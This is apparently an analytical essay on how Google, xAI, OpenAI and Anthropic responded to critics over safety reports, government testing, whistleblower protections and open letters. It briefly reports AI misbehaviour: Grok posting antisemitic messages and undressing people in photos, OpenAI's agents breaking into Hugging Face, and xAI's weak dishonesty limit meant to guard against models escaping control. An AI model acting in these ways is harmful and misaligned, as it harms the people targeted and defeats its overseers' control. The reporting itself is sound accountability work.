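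The first prominent criticism came on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted the lack of a report with Google's promises. The latest of these were the Seoul commitments. In July 2023, Google had also agreed with the White House to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art, and to include its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google didn't answer the reporters' questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models.

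Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Sources differ on whether it was six or eight pages long, and it had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The company concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document also mentioned "third-party external testers", whom the model card had left out, but did not name them. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* notes that Google published further technical reports up to June, none of which named the testers or disclosed whether a government had been involved.

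In July, the British government was asked in Parliament for its assessment of whether Google had kept its Seoul promises. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not say whether Google had complied (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She replied that she expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in discussions with every major developer, and she welcomed a framework that Google had recently published on deception in AI models.

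### Sixty parliamentarians write to Demis Hassabis

On 29 August PauseAI UK, a campaign group, published an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Its volunteers had emailed their members of parliament to ask for signatures, and 60 parliamentarians from across the parties signed, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne. (The list has since grown to 63.) In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and called on it to:

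1. define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
2. publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
3. state for every release which government agencies and independent bodies are testing the model, and exactly when.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that "UK AISI and other third-party testers" had checked Gemini 2.5. The company also answered the question it had left open in April, telling TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

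So the official statement was true but rather misleading. A government tester who gets a model after release can still find flaws for the company to fix, but can no longer influence the decision to release it. Pre-release access had been patchy from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024, before the summit, that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the institute this access had not yet done so.

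PauseAI argues that Google explicitly violated paragraph VIII by not disclosing whether governments were involved, and violated the spirit of paragraph I by reporting late and leaving outside testing out of its first report. The first charge is strong because Google said nothing for months about the one thing companies are meant to explain under that paragraph. The second is weaker because Google says it ran its own tests before release, and paragraph I requires companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

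Zach Stein-Perlman, who has long tracked AI companies' safety practices, disliked the letter for other reasons. He thought most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally, so the day of public release is a poor moment to focus on. He also pointed out that the promise to report capabilities had no deadline. His main objection was that other companies did far worse. He ranked Google third or better among developers at publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. After some argument, he accepted that Google had, on balance, not fully complied, though he didn't much care about these particular commitments.

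Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, did not dispute that other companies had broken promises too. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool in February 2025, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Miller told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A campaigner who wants a concession has reason to pick a nearby company with a good reputation to protect, even if it isn't the worst offender.

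Stein-Perlman also worried that a deadline on release day would rush the tests and take up safety staff's time, and would have preferred a deadline one month later. The parliamentarians had asked Google only to name a publication date, so a commitment to publish within a month of release would have met their request.

### Gemini 3 and the upgrade that followed

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and this time published a model card and safety results with it. thezvi, a frequent critic of such reports, acknowledged the improvement over the previous release.

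Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is also much more substantial than the April card. It covers weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), hacking, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, with an exploratory look at misalignment. For each area, Google defines the capability threshold and explains why it believes the model has not reached it. In hacking, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results put it over an "alert threshold", an early warning, but not over the capability threshold.

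Google also describes some outside findings. One group of testers found that the model could save time for technically trained people who wanted to misuse chemistry or biology, but that it gave untrained people little help and sometimes hindered them. Another assessment rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four levels. The testers used an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one.

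The safety report calls these groups only "third party evaluator(s)", and thezvi could not understand why. Google was willing to name some of its testers elsewhere. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode on launch day, and Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, named the same three in December. A reader can learn that Apollo tested Gemini 3 and that somebody rated its nuclear knowledge as moderately dangerous, but can't tell which tester made which finding. More precise reporting is possible, since Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for OpenAI and the subjects each covered.

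The more important change was in Google's work with UK AISI. Google announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it had given the institute early access to the model. In December the two signed a joint research agreement, under which Google shares models, data and ideas.

A fuller report also lets critics raise objections that they could not have raised to the six or eight pages published in April. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Google revised its framework in September 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the revised method, which Google calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". In *Gemini 3*, thezvi suspected that Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge (the practical skill that laboratory workers gain on the job) without a good plan for noticing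 when a model acquires it.

Google's safety reporting improved less for upgrades. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November, it held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, so that safety testers could try it before subscribers did. In February 2026 it launched a much stronger version of Deep Think without any safety results. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode publicly asked whether he had missed the report. After correcting its first statement, Google explained that it didn't consider the increase in capability large enough for its safety framework to require a new assessment. It had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly, according to thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Thezvi welcomed the tests but objected to both the reasoning and the delay.

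This could happen under Google's framework. The company runs its full set of dangerous-capability tests for the first external deployment of a new model, and repeats the risk assessment for later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google itself decides whether an improvement is material, as it had earlier decided which models were experimental. It had released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, so it had in practice given up the argument that an unfinished model needs no report. With Deep Think, it argued instead that an upgrade wasn't a new model.

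### How much the critics changed at Google

The article in Fortune had little to do with Google's release of the model card in April. The card appeared a week after the article, but Google had called a report "forthcoming" a week before the article, and Doshi had already said when it would come. The line about outside testers that Google added on 28 April is more likely to have been a response to the press, because reporters had asked about exactly that and the first version didn't address it.

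Outside criticism had its clearest effect in August, when Google answered a question about UK AISI that it had left unanswered for more than four months. It answered when a reporter called about a letter from 60 parliamentarians. Google named testers and disclosed that the institute had received access after the release. This was the information the parliamentarians were asking for, and no law required Google to provide it. But Google conceded little, because the answer described one past model and committed the company to nothing.

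It is harder to credit the letter for the Gemini 3 report, which came nearly twelve weeks later. Google has not said that the letter played any part. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more information than earlier cards, but presents this as help for developers who build on the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google met the request about deployment in practice and partly met the request to name testers. It appears never to have published the timeline. A strong rival explanation is that Google was preparing for the EU code of practice, which it had signed that summer, and California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September, as a company of its size would have been by November.

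Neither law explains why Google gave UK AISI early access, since neither gives a British agency any right to it. British politicians had just raised this issue, and Google employs a large part of its AI staff in London. If the letter had a lasting effect on practice, early access for UK AISI is the most likely example. But Google had cooperated with the institute since November 2023, so it may have been returning to its usual practice after a hurried release.

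Google has partly adopted what its critics asked for, but this still depends on its goodwill. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges that version an improvement overall but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

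### xAI's framework and the Grok 4 report

xAI had further to go. It published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the French summit. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. In May The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that the deadline had passed without a word from the company. It also objected that the draft did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which is what paragraph III of the Seoul commitments requires.

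The Midas Project got no visible response. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, one day after the existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the following week safety researchers at rival companies complained publicly, which is rare. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their release practices, but argued that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented their findings. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

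Barak and Marks worked for competitors, but their complaint was very easy to check, because anyone could see that the document did not exist.

The final framework and a model card for Grok 4 are both dated 20 August. That was 42 days after the model's release and more than three months after the deadline xAI had set itself. (TIME reported as late as 29 August that xAI had released no safety report on Grok 4, so the company seems to have made little noise about it.) The card gave scores on tests of biology, chemistry and hacking, and described filters for dangerous requests. From then on xAI, like Google, published a card with its next major model:

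| Model | Released | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | February 2026 | Promised after launch | Not known |

The researchers' criticism may well have led xAI to publish the documents sooner. They came out about five weeks later and supplied what the critics had said was missing. But xAI credited nobody, and the framework had been overdue since May. xAI also had a legal reason to act. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the code of practice. The public record doesn't show how much the criticism, the missed deadline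 and the new rules each influenced xAI.

xAI's new framework has a weak safeguard against a model escaping human control. It sets a limit on a test of dishonesty, but xAI could still release a model that lied in just under half of the cases. Stein-Perlman, who had thought Google was the wrong target, called the framework "dreadful". The model cards count as partial adoption rather than a symbolic response, because staff now have to produce one for each major release. The framework is closer to a symbolic response, since such a loose limit would hardly ever stop a release.

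In 2026 California law began to require safety documents from xAI. The company had explained none of its framework revisions, according to Zhu, and it did not become noticeably more open about them once the requirement began. At the end of December 2025 it had sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### Sexualised images, and a response within days

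xAI moved much faster when regulators took an interest. Around the turn of the year, users of X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request, and they used it on large numbers of women and on some children. On 9 January 2026 the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics took as turning the abuse into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to a tenth of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. On the same day X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users or anyone else.

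In five days, the company had gone from a half-measure to roughly what its critics wanted, whereas it had taken more than six months to turn a draft framework into a final one. Newspapers, politicians and victims were demanding the same thing as the regulators, who were themselves responding to the outcry, so the change can't be credited to the regulators alone. The fix was also incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes produce such images, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

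The two demands differed in how easily the public could understand them, as well as in the power behind them. Anyone can understand why a chatbot shouldn't undress strangers, and the images were public, but few people outside the field noticed that Grok 4 had no model card. This fits the prediction that companies respond faster to complaints that ordinary users understand, although in this case legal power and public anger arrived together. xAI could also answer the complaint about images by blocking a type of request, without disclosing anything about how it tests its models.

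### Reports that the law now requires

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn in April 2025 that if developers kept falling short of their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies couldn't avoid. California passed a law with such requirements within six months. It is hard to show that the late reports at Google and xAI caused this, because the state had been debating AI safety bills since early 2024, but the law covers much of what the parliamentarians had asked of Google.

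SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, except to people who are mainly developing or testing it, so calling a public release "experimental" no longer excuses a developer from publishing the report. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

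SB 53 leaves two gaps that matter in these cases. A developer must disclose the extent of outside testing but need not name the testers or give dates. For existing models, the duty applies only to "substantially modified" versions, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether a modification is substantial. The law was already in force when Google launched the stronger Deep Think without safety results.

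New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU code of practice agrees to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models before putting the model on the European market. It also agrees to have outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply whether or not a developer signs, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The public may see less than under Californian law, because signatories have to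 publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Under these laws, a company in Google's position in March 2025 would now have to publish something on the day of release. None of them requires it to give a model to UK AISI, which became a problem for the institute in September 2026.

### Washington asks for the first look

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

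Anthropic had apparently already gone along with this. It had kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only certain American organisations could use it while the company worked with the government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British testers.

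The companies didn't strictly break their word, since the Seoul text puts home governments first and UK AISI's access had always been voluntary. But they had been giving the institute models before release for some time, and a request from their own government was apparently enough to interrupt this. The parliamentarians had needed a public letter to learn when Google had shared one model.

The administration reversed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that it had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*,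 called the reversal a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to push for international regulation. British law does not require developers to share their unreleased models with UK AISI.

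## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of employees who speak up

OpenAI once made departing employees choose between keeping their equity and staying free to criticise the company. It dropped the practice in May 2024, six days after a news report about it. Current and former staff then asked AI companies for wider protection for employees who warn about risks, and the companies have granted only part of what they asked for.

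### Six days in May 2024

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. The units vested over several years, and employees normally expect to keep vested equity. But OpenAI's paperwork gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, and allowed the company to cancel the vested units of anyone who refused. Most releases only waive the employee's legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's also barred signers indefinitely from disparaging the company or revealing that the agreement existed.

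OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff by excluding them from sales of their units. Because the company was privately owned, people could usually turn their units into cash only in sales it organised, and its documents let it decide who could take part.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He was risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The story then came out quickly:

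- *17 May.* The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements and the threat to vested equity. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, had just left the company.
- *18 May.* Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.
- *22 May.* Vox published details from the documents themselves. Altman's signature was on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI these powers over equity. Vox also reported that OpenAI had given some leavers only seven days to sign.
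- *23 May.* OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to disparage the company, except where the promise was mutual, and took the clause out of its standard paperwork.

OpenAI took a few weeks longer to address its rules for share sales. In June, after CNBC reported that former staff faced worse terms than current staff, the company promised to treat both groups alike.

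OpenAI did what its critics wanted, so this case counts as adoption. The main rival explanation comes from Altman, who said the company had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. That may be true, but a plan to improve the forms for future leavers doesn't explain why, within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to people who had left long before. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, said OpenAI released him from his agreement following Vox's reporting.

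This criticism was unusually effective for several reasons. Altman first apologized for a clause he said he hadn't known about, but the documents made it hard to stop at an apology. The complaint was also about one clause in one form, so anyone could see what would fix it and check whether OpenAI had done so. Finally, if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, as it said, it lost little by giving up the right to do so, and the change delayed no product.

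Current staff probably mattered most, because they held the same equity under the same terms and most would leave one day. Customers who can easily switch brands are important in Baron's theory of activism, and OpenAI's engineers could switch employers at least as easily.

In summer 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements as well. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that some agreements had contained such terms. He said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern. That date, nine days after OpenAI's memo, suggests that Anthropic reviewed its own contracts because of the controversy at OpenAI. In October Anthropic wrote the promise into its safety framework.

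### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports. They asked every company developing advanced AI to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
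2. It will set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

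Platformer complained that the signatories called their company reckless but gave few details. The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements were blocking them, which would explain the lack of detail. The law didn't help them much either. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

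OpenAI was already following much of the first principle by the time the letter appeared. The other principles required more than deleting a contract clause. To accept the fourth, a company has to let an employee decide when its internal processes have failed, and then tolerate that employee disclosing confidential information.

### Senators ask about retaliation

That July, the Washington Post reported that employees thought OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Anonymous whistleblowers had also complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

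OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required them to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, the senators asked, among other things, whether OpenAI followed these practices itself and, if so, what its policies were and to whom the channels reported. They requested a reply by 13 August.

Altman responded publicly on 1 August that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns, and pointed to the terms it had dropped in May. That autumn the company published its internal policy on raising concerns. Staff can report to managers, company lawyers or an anonymous hotline. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that confidentiality agreements don't stop anyone from going to a government agency.

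OpenAI took four or five months after the Right to Warn letter to publish this policy, compared with six days for the exit agreements. The policy closely matches what the senators had asked OpenAI to describe, so they probably deserve some credit. But OpenAI named no critic as the reason, and the earlier scandal had already given it plenty of reason to reassure its staff. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute attributed the publication to the press reports about non-disparagement. No other company graded in the index had published its full policy by then.

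The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, used this in a 2025 campaign to press the other companies to publish their policies. Anthropic published its own around the time SB 53 took effect. Either the campaign or the new law could have prompted it, and the public record gives little basis for choosing between them. Google and xAI appear to have published nothing comparable, although Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation and offers staff an ethics helpline.

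### What the companies did with the four requests

By late 2026 the results looked roughly like this:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risks | Adopted in May 2024 | Adopted in 2024 | No specific public promise |
| Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly adopted (internal hotline) | Partly adopted (internal channel) | Internal channels only |
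| Open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Partly adopted, and disputed since October 2026 | Partly adopted | No specific public promise |
| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |

Former employees have gained the most. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and immediately warned the public about the company. Someone bound by OpenAI's old terms would have had to break the exit agreement or lose equity to do the same.

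The companies have met the second request only internally. Staff can report concerns anonymously inside the company, and they can approach a regulator on their own, but none of these companies is known to run a process for passing concerns to an independent organisation, which was the useful part of the request for staff who distrust management.

There is less evidence about how companies treat staff who use the internal channels. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports on a California lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as part of a pattern. OpenAI said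 the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from such a dispute whether a company retaliated, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't easily tell either.

### What California law added in 2026

SB 53 made some of these promises legal duties on 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models may not use a contract or policy to prevent certain employees from reporting serious dangers, or punish them for doing so. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

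Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to their directors and officers at least every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule may be the most valuable part, because in cases like those at xAI and OpenAI the two sides dispute the company's motive.

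The protection is narrow, however. A risk is "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents qualify. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegality. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to the bill restricted eligibility to these employees and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

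SB 53 enforces the part of the Right to Warn letter's second request that covers raising concerns inside the company. It also protects safety staff who take concerns to the government, but it doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press, the public or an independent safety organisation.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection by covering any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal before Congress but think gaps remain. Their article is partly advocacy, since co-author Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The European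 Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The hardest test of these reforms came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Their report appeared in late August, about a month before the dismissals. Of the three, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

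OpenAI has explained the dismissals consistently but only in general terms. On 1 October it said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later added that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

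Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. METR declined to comment. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked OpenAI's intellectual property. He denies leaking any. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

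On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes.

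Later reports described a different outside contact. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging service Signal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

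A company with valuable secrets has reason to worry when staff discuss work with outsiders in disappearing messages. OpenAI may have been especially nervous because, as Free Press Journal reports, the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But disappearing messages are also an ordinary privacy setting, and they leave little evidence for either side. Redwood was a partner in the investigation, so some contact with its staff is unsurprising, but that doesn't show that every subject was permitted.

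Much of the dispute is therefore about the rules. Both sides agree that the researchers worked closely with outsiders and that Wang opened an executive's email. OpenAI says its policies were clear, and the researchers say they followed the norms of the time. OpenAI could have good reasons to keep the details from the public, such as privacy or a possible lawsuit. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI also would not give the researchers specific reasons in writing, which is harder to explain. The public evidence establishes neither retaliation nor a serious breach of confidentiality.

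OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. The exit agreements became public weeks after the dismissals, but neither their removal nor the later policy on raising concerns settled what staff may discuss with outside experts.

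The 2024 reform seems to have protected people who have left OpenAI. The three researchers criticised the company publicly within about a week of losing their jobs, and their letter mentions no threat to their equity. The reform does not protect employees from dismissal, however, and SB 53 might not have helped the researchers much. That law protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR and Redwood are not among them, so it would not cover a disclosure to either, even about a catastrophic danger. If Balesni raised such a danger with executives who had authority to investigate it, that conversation could be protected.

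### What OpenAI agreed to afterwards

The researchers ended their letter by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. The last recommendation included setting clear rules on how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

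Agreement alone is a symbolic response. In November OpenAI did set some rules for its new embedded evaluators from Apollo Research, but the rules were restrictive. Huo reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Staff now know more about what contact is allowed, but the channel is of little use to someone who wants to raise a concern without their employer knowing.

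On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked eleven sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer.

The lawmakers' letter also raised the problem that protection from retaliation doesn't ensure executives act on employees' warnings. It cites New York Times reporting that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

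## Open letters on pausing AI and on OpenAI's nonprofit control

Like the House Democrats' letter to OpenAI, most open letters to AI companies have no legal force. Two of the most widely signed, in 2023 and 2025, called for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the companies kept developing it. In April 2025, fewer than 40 people and organisations instead wrote to two state officials who could block a decision OpenAI had announced but not yet carried out. OpenAI changed its plan eighteen days later, although the officials had started examining the plan long before the letter.

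### The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than it for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to ban AI research in general or take existing products off the market. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

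The companies declined to pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, thought the concerns deserved to be heard but didn't see how a pause could work without governments. He had a point, since a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors.

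Altman's answer described plans OpenAI already had, since it had only just finished GPT-4, so it doesn't show that the company complied with the letter. Google did what the signatories had asked it not to do. It announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July and released its first Grok model in November. No major developer announced a pause.

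### The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the institute's announcement, the ban should stay until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, put the total at over 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute soon reported almost 65,000, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

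This statement gave no company a specific task or deadline, whereas the parliamentarians who wrote to Google could point to a missing document. None of the largest developers appears to have published a reply. Six days after the statement came out, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, Microsoft set up a team to pursue superintelligence and promised to keep the technology under human control. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic released new flagship models the same month.

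### Whether the letters moved legislators

Supporters of such letters argue that even if no company complies, a letter can make a risk respectable to discuss, and legislators may then act.

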